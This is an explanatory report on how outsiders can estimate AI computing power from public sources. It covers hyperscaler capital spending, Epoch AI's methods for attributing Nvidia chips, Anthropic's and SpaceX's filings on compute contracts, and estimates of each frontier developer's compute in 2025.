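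Companies' announced plans may differ from their actual capex. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a widely repeated total of $828 billion for 2026. That total adds up the top of the planned range for five companies, including SpaceX but not Oracle. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September. They would need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in three months to meet their plans, and companies sometimes miss such targets.

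### The latest figures and the trend

The table below gives each company's most recent quarter. The figures for Amazon and Alphabet come from Fitzgerald, and those for Meta come from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The Microsoft figures come from a Chinese news report, 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), and the Oracle figures from another, 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

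| Company | Latest quarter | Capex | A year earlier | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July–September 2026 | $78.7 billion | $36.1 billion | Cash payments and finance leases |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | $51.4 billion | $24.0 billion | Cash payments |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion | Cash payments, new finance leases and unpaid equipment |
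| Meta | July–September 2026 | $34.9 billion | $19.4 billion | Cash payments and repayments on finance leases |
| Oracle | June–August 2026 | $28.5 billion | $8.5 billion | Cash payments |
| Total | | $238.7 billion | $122.9 billion | |

The total rose by about 94% in a year. To find the longer trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of the five companies' combined quarterly capex:

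ln(capex) = *a* + *b* × time in years

annual growth = e^*b* − 1

Capital spending grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, based on the best fit, doubling about every 15 months. The 90% confidence range of 66% to 78% reflects how closely past quarters follow the fitted line, not how long the trend will last.

Spending followed the trend in the first quarter of 2026, when the companies spent $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch had projected in February, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Two more quarters of growth at 72% a year would have brought spending to about $203 billion, well short of the $239 billion in the table. Epoch defines capital spending differently from the companies, but probably not differently enough to explain a $36 billion gap, so growth seems to have sped up during 2026. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, because a worldwide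 shortage of memory chips has made servers more expensive.

Anyone can repeat this calculation because companies attach standard machine-readable labels to the figures in their filings. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* uses the labels for cash payments to build a similar series. If the two series matched, that would confirm only the arithmetic, since both use numbers from the same filings.

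### How much of it is for AI

No hyperscaler reports how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment were $94.8 billion higher in the year to September 2026 than in the year before, and the company said the increase "primarily reflects" AI investment, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). "Primarily" could mean 55% of the increase or 95%. Outside analysts estimate the AI share of capex, which CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts at about 75% for 2026, but they have no company figure to check their estimates against.

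Some companies do say what kinds of asset they bought, which narrows the question. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment and the other 35% to data centers. At Microsoft, about 75% of capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, compared with about half a year earlier, as 财联社 reports. Applying those shares to the totals gives

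July–September 2025: 50% × $34.9 billion ≈ $17 billion

July–September 2026: 75% × $45.2 billion ≈ $34 billion

Microsoft's spending on short-lived equipment roughly doubled, while its total capital spending rose by only 30%. The equipment figure is more informative about AI chips, but it somewhat overstates the growth in AI hardware because it includes ordinary servers and because memory prices rose.

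Companies also buy equipment just to replace what has worn out. Epoch AI reduces that problem for Microsoft by using its balance sheet, where

closing assets at original cost = opening assets + additions − disposals

Replacements mostly cancel out, since the old server comes off the balance sheet as the new one goes on. In the second half of 2025 Microsoft's assets grew by $68 billion on this measure, with 57% of the growth in computer equipment and 39% in buildings. The timing differs from that of cash capex, because equipment enters the balance sheet when it arrives but counts as cash capex only when the company pays for it. Microsoft's unpaid bills for such assets rose by about $16 billion in those six months. Of the five companies, only Microsoft and Meta publish this breakdown every quarter.

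### Data centers that somebody else owns

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash on capex than their operations brought in. Epoch AI had projected something like this, because operating cash flow at the five companies it studied was growing by about 23% a year while their cash capex was growing by 70%. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or find someone else to pay for their data centers.

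Meta owns 20% of two data center projects that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on the one in Texas in 2028 and the one in Louisiana in 2029. Outside investors are funding the other 80%, about $33 billion, which won't appear in Meta's capex as construction spending. Fitzgerald is unsure whether Meta's own $8 billion will appear there or only as an investment on the balance sheet. The Louisiana venture pays for buildings, power and cooling, while Meta buys the servers, so this arrangement removes far more facility spending than chip spending from Meta's capex.

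Outside investors can own the chips too. They share ownership of Colossus 2, a data center in the Memphis area where xAI, SpaceX's AI business, trains models. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts all of it as xAI's.

These projects are off the balance sheet, but companies have to describe large lease commitments in the notes to their accounts. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, according to BTW Media. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Meta's future data center leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. By October, Meta's future commitments of all kinds exceeded $800 billion, just under half of it for leases that had not begun, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report.

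Lease and purchase commitments can show construction plans years before the data centers open, but they are a poor measure of the pace of construction. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments covers energy and goods for resale as well as equipment for its own use. Purchase commitments for servers also become capex on delivery, so adding commitments to capex can count the same spending twice.

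Oracle's capex is distorted in the opposite direction. Other companies own most of its data center buildings, so nearly all its capex goes on equipment, and a dollar of it buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. That may be changing, because chips that customers bring can run in Oracle's data centers without entering its capex. In September 2026 Oracle said more than $30 billion of new AI contracts would need no extra capital from the company, partly because customers would pay in advance or bring their own hardware, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the earnings call.

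### Estimating who owns Nvidia's chips

Buyers do not report how many chips they have, so Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, including $51.2 billion in one quarter late in the year, as The Stack's *Jensen Huang* reported. Epoch combines revenue with reports of average prices to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia sold. It then excludes the weaker models Nvidia designed for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy.

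Nvidia's comments on its quarterly results are more useful for estimating the hyperscalers' combined share of its revenue than its filings, which give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them. Many of those customers are server makers that pass the chips on. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud service providers made up about 50% of data center revenue. Epoch AI takes these providers to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said instead that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, and its finance chief explained that this meant the top five, which now included Meta. Including Meta should have raised the share to about 60%, so the largest buyers' share had fallen even though the reported figure barely changed.

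Even these statements are partly estimates. Nvidia sells many of its chips through intermediaries and, according to its annual report, works out the final buyers from order information, product specifications and other data.

To divide the hyperscalers' share by company, Epoch AI uses outside analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Alphabet, as of January 2025. Omdia, a research firm, estimated purchases of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 at 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch averages the two sources and divides by 0.88, because data center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Meta's share, for example, comes to

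9.5% of total revenue ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11% of data center revenue

The same method gives about 21% for Microsoft and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

Those shares describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 37% in 2024 and Oracle had less than 8%, so some of their shares must have grown for the four to reach the 50% that Nvidia reported for 2025. Epoch raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and put Oracle at 7% to 8%. It raised Meta to about 13% because of Meta's capex.

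Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other customers do, so their share of the chips is a little larger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then

chips per dollar, compared with the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips for their money.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input, such as a company's share, a range of plausible values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates how many chips each company owns, and repeats this many times. If the input ranges are sensible, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Some ranges are wide, such as 30% to 60% for Meta's share in the similar model for AMD's chips. The spread does not account for a mistake common to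 every run, such as a wrong assumption about which companies Nvidia calls large cloud providers.

### Meta in 2025

Meta spent $72 billion on capex in 2025. Estimates of how many chips it bought depend on its share of Nvidia's sales, which analysts put at 11%, while Epoch adopted 13%. They also depend on Nvidia's total sales in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters, or 7% to 8% of the total, which implies that Nvidia sold roughly 6.7 million in that period. Scaling that up by revenue gives about 10 million for the year, or $20,000 of Nvidia revenue per H100e.

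| Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue | 11% | 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Implied spending on Nvidia products | $22 billion | $26 billion |
| As a share of Meta's capex | 31% | 36% |
| Implied purchases, before the price adjustment | 1.1 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |

The two points are worth $4 billion, or about 200,000 H100e. That is not far below the 250,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, had by September 2025, when it was one of the largest AI data centers in the world. The uncertainty about one company's purchases is therefore equivalent to enough chips for a very large training run. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, some 60 times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

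Epoch prefers 13% as the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue because of the trend in Meta's capex. In 2024, 11% of Nvidia's $115 billion in data center revenue was about $12.7 billion, or 32% of Meta's $39 billion capex. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue stayed at 11% in 2025, the portion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would fall to 31%, which seems odd when AI was presumably driving the increase in capex. At 13%, that portion would rise to 36%.

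This argument is reasonable but not decisive. Meta could have spent more of its budget on buildings, AMD's chips or chips of its own design. Epoch AI sketched a separate model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex, and it gave Meta a share of about 11%. In January 2024, Meta announced plans that would have given it about 12.5% of that year's sales of Hopper chips (the H100's generation), but it never confirmed whether it had met them. Both shares fit the evidence, so a careful reader would use the whole range.

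Better disclosure makes for a much tighter estimate. CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out AI chips, stated in its prospectus that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The additions work out at

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs ≈ 1,470 watts per GPU

which fits H100s and the closely related H200s, including the rest of the server. CoreWeave then reported its power capacity every quarter, from which Epoch AI estimated that it owned between 811,000 and 866,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch also checked the result against sales. At typical rental prices, the estimated chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Two figures that hyperscalers rarely publish, GPU counts and power capacity, made most of the difference.

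### Why Google and Amazon are harder

The capex check works for Meta and Microsoft because both rely mainly on Nvidia. Google also uses its own chips, called TPUs. Its capex was about $90 billion in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta's, yet analysts think it bought less from Nvidia than Meta did. Spending on TPUs could explain this. Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on the chips alone, according to Epoch AI, and probably several times that including the surrounding servers, buildings and power equipment. These figures are consistent with the analysts' view, but they would also fit a fairly wide range of Nvidia purchases.

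Amazon also designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, but its capital spending covers warehouses too. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the $220 billion planned for 2026 includes robots and satellites. Fitzgerald puts the third-quarter capital spending of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, at $51.1 billion. That is 65% of the company's total, although his post gives the share as over 73%. Even the cloud division's figure combines spending on Nvidia chips, Trainium chips and servers unrelated to AI.

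For 2025 and earlier, Epoch AI could assume that Google owned every TPU and Amazon owned every Trainium chip. That assumption is becoming less reliable. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's design partner, in late 2025 and early 2026. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, reports that Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. Chips that a company plans to sell count as inventory, not capex. Alphabet's spending on inventory for TPU sales was large enough to reduce its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

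### How far the evidence goes

Capex is most reliable as evidence of direction and scale. Cash payments have grown 70% a year and the broader measure that includes finance leases has grown 72%, so spending is growing very fast by either definition. A general halt in construction would also be hard to hide, although existing contracts might keep capex high for several quarters after companies stopped signing new ones.

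Capex figures in public filings can also set an upper limit on what a company has bought, which makes them useful for testing press reports. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene. Epoch AI doubted the dollar figure because complete racks cost less than $50,000 per chip, which would make the total about $20 billion, and because Oracle's entire capex for the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion.

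The limit is loose for most purposes. If Meta had spent its whole $72 billion on Nvidia hardware at $20,000 per H100e, it would have bought 3.6 million H100e, around three times either estimate above. The limit also applies only to hardware that a company buys for itself or holds under a finance lease, not to hardware that customers bring or outside investors own. Both of those arrangements are becoming more common.

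Capital spending provides very little evidence of where AI chips are. Companies report it for the whole business rather than for each site, and the largest buyers are only part of the market. Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully identify. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. The top of that range is more than Meta bought from Nvidia in all of 2025. Nvidia's revenue includes the smuggled chips, but its accounts don't distinguish them from other sales.

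Capex also doesn't show how companies use the chips. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center. Meta might then use them to train a new model, answer users' questions or choose which ads to show, and it would report the same capex in each case.

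## Tracing computing power from its owners to the developers that use it

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models but own few chips, so capital spending figures mostly cover the companies that rent chips to them. To trace compute from the factory to a model, an outsider has to find out who owns the chips, who rents them, who controls them and what they are used for.

A 2026 deal for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems shows that computing power can be designed, owned and used by different companies. The industry often measures computing power by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 American homes. The owner is AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this purpose, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It buys the equipment with up to $34.5 billion from lenders and leases it to Anthropic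 for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic also rents space at five data centers from Fluidstack, which rents it from the buildings' owners. Google designed the chips and guarantees some of Fluidstack's rent, but it doesn't own this equipment, so its capital spending doesn't include it.

Control means deciding which jobs the chips run and being able to stop them. The company that rents the chips usually has control, but Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs the chips that serve those customers. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but has no operational control, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. Counting those chips as OpenAI's would raise its total computing power by around 25%, or 50% at most. Control can also change hands,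 since Broadcom can take over Anthropic's TPU lease if Anthropic defaults.

### How a compute contract appears in filings

A rental contract can appear in both companies' accounts. The buyer reports compute already delivered as an expense, and compute it has promised to pay for later as a purchase commitment, which the notes often break down by year. If the contract counts as a lease of particular buildings or equipment, the buyer adds it to the balance sheet only when the owner makes them available. Until then, the notes include it among leases that have not yet begun.

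The seller counts the same contract in its remaining performance obligations, or backlog, which it normally reports as one total for all its customers. Amazon's cloud division had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that, but nobody could have worked this out from Amazon's total alone. Cape Fear Advisors, which writes a financial newsletter comparing companies' filings, says in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that before Anthropic published its prospectus, its two largest known compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the sellers' filings only inside larger totals.

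The contract terms determine how much a commitment is worth as evidence. Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic have a "true-up," which means that Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less than it promised:

total payment = the larger of (compute used, agreed minimum)

A true-up makes payment fairly certain but weakens the link between payment and use, since Anthropic could pay in full for chips that sit idle. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. The Microsoft contract is similar, but Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

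### Anthropic's compute bill, version by version

Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its October 26 prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The November 2 amendment added the third quarter, when the cost rose 77% to $9.86 billion. Revenue rose only 47%, so compute costs went from 48% to 58% of revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). These quarterly accounts are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

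About half of the third-quarter cost, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Its computing power therefore probably grew by less than 77%. Converting the bill into chips at a fixed price would overestimate the growth.

Future commitments are much larger, and the figures changed between versions of the prospectus. The first row of the table comes from press accounts of a draft, which Parekh summarized. The figures for October 26 come from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

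| Version | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | All commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, as the press described it on October 20 | $111 billion | $110 billion | $31 billion | Up to $750 billion |
| Prospectus of October 26 | At least $114.5 billion | At least $110.0 billion | At least $44.9 billion | Left blank |
| Amendment of November 2 | At least $121.3 billion | At least $110.0 billion | At least $44.9 billion | $895.4 billion |

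The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information is "not complete and may be changed." An amendment of November 10 did change the total, raising it again to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Some of the change was real, because Anthropic was still signing and amending contracts in October. Some of it came from different ways of counting. On October 26 two articles in Fortune drew different totals from the same prospectus. Forlini's was $542 billion to $567 billion, which includes $125 billion to $150 billion of extra capacity that would start between 2028 and 2031. Sean identifies this as Google TPU compute that Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. The other article, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave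 at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Its figure includes "at least" $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which matches

$110.0 billion (Amazon) + $114.5 billion (Google) + $44.9 billion (Microsoft) + $120.5 billion (SpaceX) = $389.9 billion

But the SpaceX figure is a maximum under contracts that either side can cancel, so "at least" is too strong.

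Leases for equipment that Broadcom supplies are another large part of the bill, at $161.2 billion as of October 26, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Rijo also reports that Broadcom helps to finance the rent through notes of up to $42 billion, on which Anthropic owes 9% interest.

The total is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic will have. About half of it, on the November 10 figures, is due after 2030, and some as late as 2045. Of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 version, $213.8 billion was for arrangements that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda will lapse if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building.

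The amount due within a year is more informative. Anthropic expected to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, about 1.8 times the $39 billion or so that four quarters at the third quarter's cost would come to. The company was therefore planning for its compute to keep growing quickly, but the ratio is only a rough guide to that growth because payments and costs don't fall in exactly the same periods.

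### What a supplier's filing can reveal about its customer

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but it didn't give a price. Two weeks later, SpaceX published the price in its prospectus. Under the terms that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes from it, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson then confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

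The final SpaceX prospectus, on June 12, gave the number of GPUs as about 325,000, across Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). That is enough to estimate the price:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours a month ≈ $5.30 per GPU-hour

This is about twice the $2.50 assumed earlier for an H100. Some of the Colossus GPUs are faster than an H100, which explains part of the difference, but Epoch AI also suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

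SpaceX did not attach the agreements, and SEC staff asked about this in May. SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic, which is the test for whether an ordinary business contract must be filed. It said that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice and that other customers would easily take the capacity while AI compute was scarce. By the third quarter, a single compute customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue.

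SpaceX's quarterly report calls that customer only "Customer B," since the rule on large customers doesn't require names. On October 29 Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. The two companies' accounts support this. SpaceX's revenue from Customer B was

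34.5% × $14.575 billion ≈ $5.03 billion

and Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter. Neither filing connects the two numbers, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, and Anthropic's could include other suppliers. But this is corroboration, since the figures come from different companies. Together with Bloomberg's report, it makes the identification very likely.

The price in SpaceX's prospectus soon went out of date. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, a Chinese report by 龙, says that in late September Reuters described a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that put the SpaceX deal at up to $84.5 billion. The public version of October 26 put it at up to $120.5 billion, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month in December. The companies had also postponed the earliest date on which either could give notice, to January 2027 for one agreement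 and March 2027 for the other. If either company gave notice as early as possible, both agreements would end by the end of May, and Anthropic would have paid less than $19 billion for the six months from December. SpaceX's filings after June did not give the new terms, so for several months the most recent official description of the deal was wrong.

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Broadcom said in an SEC filing that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom also said that Anthropic's use of this capacity depended on its "continued commercial success," a condition that Anthropic's announcement did not mention.

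Broadcom's figure of 3.5 gigawatts was more precise but covered only part of the deal. A later funding announcement, posted on the website of the Singaporean state investor GIC, gives five gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, and up to five more with Amazon. Broadcom's figure was therefore almost a third below the total for the Google and Broadcom agreement.

### Matching both sides' filings

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) tested whether outsiders can usually check a developer's compute deals against its suppliers' filings, as the SpaceX and Broadcom cases might suggest. It compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with everything Anthropic's partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. It found 18 ties, counting each kind of relationship separately, so Google's investment in Anthropic and its cloud contract with Anthropic count as two.

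Anthropic and its partner named each other in their filings for only four of the 18 ties, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the cloud company Nscale. Eight ties were named only in Anthropic's prospectus, and four only in the partner's filings. For example, Akamai, which runs a cloud and content delivery network, disclosed an agreement worth about $11.6 billion, but the prospectus never mentions Akamai. For the remaining two ties, neither side's filings named the other. One was with CoreWeave, which had described the deal in press releases and an investor presentation. Two is the minimum for this group, because the list can't include ties that nobody has described anywhere.

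Among the seven suppliers that Cape Fear Advisors measured, companies were more likely to name Anthropic if its contract was large compared with their revenue. Akamai's seven-year contract is worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of its revenue, and Akamai told investors that the agreement was "no longer immaterial." Google's contract is worth about ten times as much each year but equals only 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet's 2026 filings never name Anthropic. Microsoft's filings don't name Anthropic either, and its contract equals 2.1% of its revenue. Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic although the contract equals only 1.5% of its revenue. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern follows from the materiality test. The largest contracts can be the hardest to find in a supplier's accounts, because the largest suppliers have so much revenue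 that even these contracts are a small share of it.

Even when both companies report the same item, their figures can differ. Amazon holds convertible notes from Anthropic, which are loans it can exchange for shares. At September 30, Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion, a gap of $15.7 billion. The notes had no market price, so each company had to estimate their value, and accounting rules direct the borrower to take its own credit risk into account. Some difference is therefore normal, although Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for one this large. Amazon's valuation works out to about $79 a share and Anthropic's to about $71. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, but that doesn't show which estimate was better in September.

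The gap in the notes' value is not evidence that either company misstated anything. The two accounts of the SpaceX deal differ because its terms changed. Matching works best for facts that should be the same on both sides, such as whether a contract exists, who signed it and how much was paid in a given quarter. Inventing a large compute purchase would require false accounts at two companies, usually with different auditors.

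Some suppliers are not fully independent of the developers they supply. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they benefit if it appears successful. Even when two filings agree about a contract, they don't show whether the supplier has installed the chips, where the chips are or what they are used for.

### How much compute each developer used in 2025

Filings rarely show who uses the chips, so Epoch AI estimates this from power capacity, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own research on large data centers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers at the end of 2025, and the estimates include computing power used for research, training and inference.

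| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, the ranges come from the same kind of Monte Carlo simulation that Epoch uses for chip ownership and exclude the lowest and highest 5% of results. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute.

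SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it mostly used its own data centers in Memphis, which outsiders have studied closely. Google and Meta own far more chips, but they don't report how many go to their frontier AI divisions. DeepMind's median is about a third of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's chips in frontier AI and half in the systems that choose posts and ads. Meta then began to favor frontier AI, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

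The estimate for Anthropic relies on less direct evidence. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which mostly serves Anthropic, had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented chips elsewhere, and a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by then, but some were not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used roughly 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Epoch judges that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so even a complete account of the five companies would miss a large part of it.

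The estimates also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX rented Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, to another frontier developer. That was nearly half as much compute as SpaceXAI had used in December. Neither company had to buy chips, so the transfer would not have appeared in capex.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, though its chart marks the last figure as an estimate. Epoch AI converts power into computing capacity by making assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using in each year:

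H100e = power capacity ÷ power needed per H100e

The power needed per H100e falls as newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Dividing OpenAI's power by Epoch's estimates shows how much it fell:

| End of year | Power capacity | Estimated H100e | Implied watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,100 |

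OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled. CoreWeave's additions in 2024, mainly H100s and H200s, averaged about 1,470 watts per GPU. That is close to the middle of the table, as expected for a year when those chips were common.

The least certain part of the estimate is what OpenAI meant by capacity. Epoch assumes that 1.9 gigawatts is the power drawn by the computing equipment, which is how the industry usually measures capacity. If OpenAI also counted power for cooling and other building needs, the estimate would be up to 30% lower. That would put OpenAI at about 1.2 million H100e, slightly below the bottom of Epoch's range and about level with Anthropic.

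Epoch checked the result against press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. A rough version of the check is simple to do. If OpenAI's compute grew steadily from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100e during the year, it averaged about 900,000, and

$16 billion ÷ (900,000 H100e × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.00 per H100e-hour

That is a believable price for one of the market's largest customers. With 30% fewer chips, the price would be about $2.90, which is probably more than such a customer would pay on average. Epoch likewise found a better match with spending when it counted only the computing equipment's power.

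The power and spending figures support each other, but both probably came from OpenAI, directly or through the press. Comparing them would catch a careless error or a crude exaggeration in either. A stronger test would use the cloud providers' records of what they delivered, but their published accounts usually combine OpenAI with other customers.

### Research or serving users

Epoch concludes from reported figures that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and a larger share in 2024. An even split at the end of 2025 would have left about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of released models. A limit on large training runs would therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's research compute.

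SpaceX's May prospectus is unusual in tying a training run to a particular site. It said SpaceX was training Grok 5, its next model, at Colossus 2, but the sentence didn't include the number of chips or a start or end date.

Anthropic's split is harder to establish. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. These figures probably overlap. If they were separate, they would total $12.1 billion, and since compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, it would have cost $6.5 billion in the first. But according to earlier press reports, Anthropic's compute spending roughly doubled between the two quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. The $9.7 billion looks more like all of Anthropic's compute for the half-year, in which case it doesn't show how much went to research.

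Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool," meaning that the company can move work between chips from different suppliers. It can presumably also move chips between training and serving customers as its needs change, so even an accurate split between those two uses for one quarter would be weak evidence of how the same chips were used in the next.

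## What developers publish about their models and safety

Accounts and contracts show how much compute a developer pays for, but very little about the models it builds. Outsiders learn about those mostly from documents the developer publishes. These cover subjects that annual reports wouldn't, such as how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results.

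### System cards, risk reports and safety policies

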